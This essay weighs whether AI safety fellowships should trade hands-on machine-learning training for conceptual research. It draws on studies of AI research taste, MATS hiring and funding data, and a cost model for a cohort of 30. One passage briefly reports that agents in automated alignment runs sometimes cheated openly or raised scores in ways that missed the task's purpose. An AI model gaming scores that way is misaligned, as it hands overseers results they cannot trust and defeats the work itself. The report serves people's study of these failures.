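In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) looked at choosing the better of two safety research proposals, a choice no benchmark can settle. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to find attacks that existing tests would miss. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals individually, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

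The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had rated the two proposals at least two points apart and felt strongly confident after the discussion. Researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with that preference about 77% of the time. The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

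With 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from about 50% to 70%. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, the best would have reached 60% roughly two times in five. But luck probably doesn't fully explain the result, because Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall agreement was 60%, so it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18, which is worse than guessing. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on how closely a proposal answered its question, but Baig and colleagues found that the models often judged by this anyway. When the prompt left out the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Part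 of the gap between models and people may therefore come from a bias that developers can train away.

The human figures also need careful interpretation. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised scores. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion, and 77% only after Baig and colleagues also removed close calls and limited how often any one proposal appeared. One reader estimated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal. Another pointed out in the comments on *TASTE* that the models had no chance to discuss their answers. The TASTE team accepted in reply that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

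For a conceptual course, the researchers' disagreement matters as much as the models' scores. If experienced people working alone agree this rarely, a fellow who asks two mentors about a proposal may get opposite answers, and organisers will struggle to tell whether anyone's taste has improved. The week 4 exercises could at least copy the procedure that worked best. Participants would score proposals alone, discuss them, revise their scores, and give most weight to the judgements they still felt sure of.

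### Which kinds of judgement stay scarce

Together, the two studies suggest that the important distinction is between work that has a reliable score and work that doesn't, rather than between hands-on and conceptual research. Choosing a training method takes judgement, but agents do it well when they can check their choice against a benchmark within the hour.

Jaffe and Sherburn's results fit this pattern. The best model in TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (a wide 95% interval, 1.15 to 4.37) compared with the best human attempt at each task, at about a thirtieth of the average cost. The model did not choose any of the problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn picked tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. Even so, they estimate that the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a course that taught only how to design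 the next experiment could be out of date before its graduates had finished their first project.

Models seem weaker at choosing what to study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions each field took but fell far behind on concrete approaches. A proposal can be good without resembling anything later published, so the comparison tests how well models predict researchers' choices as well as their taste.

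Evidence also suggests that full automation has not yet arrived. Owen (2026) answers the title question of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with an early "No". Staff at Arcadia Impact who studied three automated alignment projects had trouble understanding what the agents had done. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that researchers who read the logs often formed mistaken impressions. The agents sometimes cheated openly and sometimes raised the score in a way that missed the purpose of the task.

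frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls the jobs that suit agents "number-go-up tasks" and thinks that automating them would free people to build threat models, design new measures and interpret surprising results. Those are close to the contents of weeks 2 and 4 in the sample course. Week 3 is more exposed, because software can check a proof, and Hall and Myers note how quickly AI is solving difficult open problems in mathematics. A fellow with five weeks would do better to practise choosing definitions and finding hidden assumptions, as in the off-switch exercise, than to practise long proofs.

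Capabilities teams also have to decide which problems matter and whether a measure is any good, so the judgement that lasts longest is useful outside safety too. A reader complained that TASTE was almost the same as a benchmark for general research taste, which Anthropic could train its models to do well on. The TASTE team replied that skill at one kind of hard-to-check research probably doesn't carry over easily to other kinds, since models would already be much stronger if it did. It conceded that skill might carry over more in future. If people's research taste is as specific as the team thinks models' taste is, a fellow who has learned to judge threat models would still need a lot of practice before choosing a lab's next training experiment.

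## What a change of curriculum would cost

The sample conceptual course would probably make its graduates harder to employ in safety, slower to train and more dependent on short grants. The change could still be worthwhile if it kept enough people out of capabilities work, or if a few graduates found research directions that nobody else was pursuing.

### Jobs and grants

Places for theorists already seem scarce at the fellowship stage. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* breaks down the summer 2026 intake by the tracks applicants selected.

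| Track selected | Applied | Ranked by mentors | Offered a place | Share of ranked applicants offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 687 | 75 (10.9%) | 36 (5.2%) | 48% |
| Empirical | 1,683 | 147 (8.7%) | 107 (6.4%) | 73% |

Mentors put a larger share of the Theory applicants on their ranked lists, but fewer than half of those ranked got an offer. MATS seems to have had more good theory candidates than places. This evidence is weak because applicants could select several tracks, and some of the 36 may have gone to mentors who run experiments.

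The gap is probably wider after the fellowship, since most safety organisations want Iterators to work on an agenda they already have. Some employers told MATS in 2024 that they wanted about 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. In those proportions, a cohort of 30 would include at most one Connector.

A conceptual researcher who doesn't get a job can apply for a grant and work independently. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 29% of respondents had tried this. Bene, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, says 63% of past MATS scholars applied for independent research funding straight after the programme.

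Independent research can go well. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* describes a 29-year-old theorist who chose all their own research questions and expected to earn about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took about a day to write, and a decision usually came within a month. A commenter on the guide took a safer route, keeping an ordinary industry job and doing research as a hobby until another source of income was certain.

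Other accounts are less happy. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, rmoehn looks back on a four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher and names funding as the main requirement. One respondent to MATS's survey tried short-term grants and found them too stressful, and another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

The best outcome data come from the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. MATS contacted fellows about five months after a four-month extension of their research, and 18 of the 36 replied. Six were doing independent research, four were studying for a doctorate, and three had no paid position. Most of those who had considered independent research worried about its stability. The fellows were a select group, because MATS had accepted them partly on their mentors' endorsements and their research plans. The figures also don't separate conceptual researchers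 from people who ran experiments on their own, so they are only weak evidence of how a conceptual cohort would do.

Grants for individuals are moving to other funders. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small grants to people without an employer, is closing. It has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. At the $4,800 a month that MATS paid its fellows in summer 2023, the average grant would support one person for about nine months.

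EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers considered their other work more valuable, and that grants to individuals were among those that created legal complications. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts applications from individuals but starts with only about $1 million, which would pay for 23 grants of the old average size. Lightcone Commons, a new platform, expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Individuals can apply there too, but they compete with companies and established nonprofits.

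Most funding for independent researchers is temporary, and when it runs out, people don't necessarily stay in safety. Kidd has said that the best option for many people who can't get into the field is a computer science doctorate or a job at an ordinary technology company. A curriculum designed to keep people away from industry could therefore lead some of them to take industry jobs a year later.

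### Mentors, time and feedback

Conceptual fellows would also need more of senior researchers' time, which is what safety organisations lack most. Experienced researchers often disagree when they judge proposals alone, so each fellow might have two mentors. If 30 participants each spent an hour a week with each mentor, five weeks would take 300 hours of mentors' time, or seven and a half full working weeks. ARENA's participants can instead check much of their work against ready-made tests.

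Other participants could do some of this teaching, as they did at AFFINE. In the 2024 survey, 82% of MATS alumni said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. But those peers were also learning from mentors. Thirty beginners with very few experienced people among them could spend five weeks refining a bad argument.

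Five weeks is also very little time to produce research. Fellows in MATS's 2024 extension generally felt far from a publishable result after ten weeks on their projects. After four more months, about 75% had published something, even if only a blog post or some code. Conceptual researchers would probably take longer. Employers told MATS in 2024 that inexperienced Connectors tended to contribute little, but that even an inexperienced Iterator could help a team with a long list of experiments to run.

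Supporting 30 people for another year at $4,800 a month would cost about $1.7 million, which is more than the Transformative AI Fund has to start with. Some of the 30 would discover by the end that they had no talent for the work, and they would have fewer technical skills to fall back on than someone who had spent the year running experiments.

Feedback is slow even with a good mentor. Across several cohorts, MATS (2026) found that mentors' ratings of a fellow's domain skill, research execution, safety knowledge and commitment mostly rose and fell together, with a single factor explaining 60 to 70% of the variation. A fellow who gets much the same mark for everything learns little about what to improve. Someone who trains models can tell from the results when a method has failed, but a flawed threat model can look convincing for years.

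### Fewer people who can run experiments

A conceptual course would replace one that supplies safety organisations with engineers and experimentalists. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyses three years of safety and security vacancies on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The UK AI Security Institute posted 215 of them. Research skills were important for 54% of these, software engineering for 33%, and both for 21%.

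The institute would still have work for some graduates trained in conceptual work. Policy skills mattered in 39% of its vacancies, and the job board's "research" label covers conceptual work as well as experiments. At other public bodies, fewer than 12% of vacancies called for software engineering. The loss would therefore fall mainly on the few public institutes, and the nonprofits, that test models themselves.

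A change of curriculum would affect frontier labs less. Their safety teams use the same skills, but a company that advertises salaries above $300,000 can recruit engineers from the rest of the industry. A government institute would probably find that harder. If it could not hire enough people to run its own tests, it would have to rely more on what the labs report about their models, even if the new curriculum was meant to make safety research more independent of the labs.

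### The case for paying these costs

People who favour the change can reply that these drawbacks reflect what existing organisations want. One reader of MATS's 2024 findings compared asking these organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organisation with an agenda has no vacancy for someone who thinks the agenda is mistaken, though the field may badly need that person.

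They can also point to diminishing returns. If 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably found many of the easier results, and the next person will add less. MATS answered in 2024 that plenty of experiments remained, and that each agenda could take more than 100 additional Iterators if it had enough managers. That answer is now weaker in one respect, because AI agents can do a good deal of the experimental work.

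New agendas can become new organisations, which EA Funds regards as scarcer than money. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended charitable spending, with much of the early money going to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. If donors give anything close to that, grants will be much easier to get, and the field will need people with ideas worth funding. EA Funds says a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens.

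This is a good argument for training more founders of research agendas, but a weaker one for dropping hands-on work. Apollo Research's agenda came out of MATS, where most fellows run experiments. New agendas also create jobs mainly for Iterators, who need training too.

The remaining argument is that theorists depend less on the labs. A researcher who needs a lab's models, computing or salary has a reason to avoid conclusions the lab would dislike. A theorist needs none of these and can more easily ask whether the lab should be building the system at all. But some money for independent research also comes from the industry. EA Funds reports that funders are working out how to distribute billions of dollars from AI company employees. These grants wouldn't give a company control over anyone's research, but many of the donors would still have friends at the labs, and perhaps shares in them.

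### A cohort of 30

To see how much safety work a conceptual course could lose and still be the better choice, suppose a hands-on course for 30 people produces 24 safety researchers, 3 capabilities hires and 3 people who do something else. The 24 to 3 split matches MATS's ratio of eight to one. Suppose also that a conceptual course for the same 30 people produces only 1 capabilities hire.

Let $w$ be the number of safety researchers whose good work one capabilities hire cancels out, and let $S$ be the number of safety researchers from the conceptual course. The two courses do equally well when:

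$$S - w = 24 - 3w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S = 24 - 2w$$

| Safety researchers cancelled by each capabilities hire ($w$) | Net result of the hands-on course | Safety researchers the conceptual course needs | Number it can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 21 | 22 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 14 | 10 |

All the inputs are assumptions. Nobody has run the two courses side by side, and the fall from 3 capabilities hires to 1 is a guess that favours the conceptual course. If people move into capabilities work because of salaries or earlier plans, the conceptual course might also produce 3 such hires. It would then need all 24 safety researchers to break even, whatever the value of $w$.

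Kidd's 2023 exchange rate implies that $w$ is between 0.1 and 0.2 for an average capabilities researcher. At those values, losing even one safety researcher would outweigh the benefit of the conceptual course. For someone on a pretraining team, the earlier guess for $w$ was two to four, at which the course could lose four to eight safety researchers and still break even.

The MATS extension gives one rough value for $S$. Five months afterwards, 61% of the fellows who replied were working full time on AI safety, which would be about 18 people out of 30. If a conceptual cohort did as well, $w$ would have to be above 3 for the change to be worthwhile. Some of the others would presumably find safety work later, which would lower that threshold.

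The model also counts all safety researchers equally, so it undervalues the conceptual course if its best graduates are exceptional and overvalues it if most of its graduates achieve little. With $w$ at 1, the course needs 22 safety researchers, or 11 if each does twice as much good as a hands-on researcher. If each does half as much, it needs 44, which is more than its 30 participants.

The average result of conceptual training could depend on one or two people. EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to achieve little and a few great successes to make up for them, and conceptual training may well follow the same pattern. An organiser could then run several cohorts without learning whether poor results were due to the course or to bad luck. This is a reason to start small, for example by giving three of a programme's 30 places to conceptual researchers. That would risk far less and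 still train at least as many of them as employers seem to want.

### Cheaper measures

Programmes can also keep the hands-on curriculum and try to reduce the number of fellows hired for capabilities work. In the model, preventing one such hire is worthwhile if it means losing fewer than $w$ safety researchers. Most of the available measures influence where fellows take jobs without changing the skills they learn.

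| Measure | Acts on | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting for motivation | Movement | Capable people who see the risks differently |
| Lower stipends | Movement | People who can't afford the pay cut |
| Required knowledge of AI safety | Movement | Engineers who are new to the subject |
| Omitting the most commercial units | Skill transfer | Skills that safety teams also use |
| Separate intakes for safety and capabilities | Movement | Chances to place a capabilities applicant in safety |
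| Mentors from outside the labs | Movement | Some of the most valued mentors |

MATS has tried to measure motivation. It asked summer 2026 applicants to rank the risks from AI, and scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth of scores and only 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. If an applicant whom mentors ranked is compared with one they didn't, the ranked applicant has the higher score about 65% of the time. A count of applicants' previous involvement in AI safety, such as courses and research programmes, predicted whether mentors would rank them barely better than chance.

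The score is easy to collect and has some value, but it may measure knowledge more than motivation. Someone who has read the right essays can reproduce the expected order without caring much about it. An applicant with an original view of the risks might score badly, a particular problem for a programme that wanted new agendas. The analysis was also done before the fellows had done much work, so it can't show whether high scorers are less likely to take capabilities jobs.

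Applications are a weak guide even to how fellows do during the programme. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* looked at three earlier cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. Information from the applications, including test scores and education, explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the three cohorts' ratings from mentors, which included a rating for commitment to the mission. Predicting a career choice several years later is likely to be harder. Selection can probably exclude some people who plainly don't care about safety, but it can't identify the three future capabilities hires in a cohort of 30.

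When pay is lower, applicants partly select themselves. According to *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, MATS deliberately paid much less than an industry internship, though more than a comparable academic salary. That winter, MATS cut the stipend further, from $40 to $30 an hour, after feedback from alumni. Thirty percent of alumni would have come without pay, which suggests that lower pay loses fewer people than one might expect.

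A further stipend cut may drive away people who are worried about AI. An engineer with children and a mortgage can be as worried as a student who lives cheaply, but need more money. MATS's stipend for summer 2027 comes to $1,600 a week if the programme lasts 12 weeks, while Anthropic's fellowship, which now includes capabilities projects, pays $3,850. Cutting the MATS stipend further might send more experienced engineers to Anthropic.

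MATS also required applicants to know about as much as someone who had taken AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, and it advertised mainly within the AI safety community. This should discourage people who only want machine learning experience. But a serious applicant has to spend some weeks reading, and the program misses good engineers who would have become interested in safety during the fellowship.

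Omitting the most commercial units is the only measure in the table that affects skill transfer. ARENA has already dropped its unit on training at scale, for other reasons. The next candidate would be reinforcement learning (RL), but fellows in MATS's 2024 extension listed RL for language models among the subjects they wanted better material on. Safety researchers need RL to study reward hacking, and anyone who wants it for a lab job can learn it from a free textbook. Omitting it would therefore set safety teams back somewhat, with very little effect on the labs.

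Separate intakes, such as Anthropic's, cost almost nothing to run, but they affect only the first placement. They also close off movement from capabilities to safety. Under the joint application, someone who had hoped to work on RL might have been offered a safety project and come to like it.

Using mentors from outside the labs would weaken the personal contacts that lead to lab jobs. It could make the mentoring worse, since MATS's alumni benefited most from experienced mentors with plenty of time, several of whom were safety researchers at frontier labs. Fellows would also lose a reference that safety teams at those labs trust. A programme could reduce these losses by giving each fellow with a lab mentor a second adviser from a nonprofit or a university, although this would take even more of senior researchers' time.

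Hands-on programmes could also teach a little of what the conceptual course covers. In 2023 MATS required every scholar to submit a research plan after a month, setting out the threat model, how the project was supposed to help, and what the scholar would produce by when. Employers have since told MATS that fellows would benefit from learning more about forecasting, the economics of computing, and the assumptions behind different research agendas. Spending a few days on this would take only those days away from coding, and it might give some fellows a better reason to refuse a capabilities job. But MATS scholars rated seminars lower when they were compulsory, which suggests that fellows would resent having to attend.
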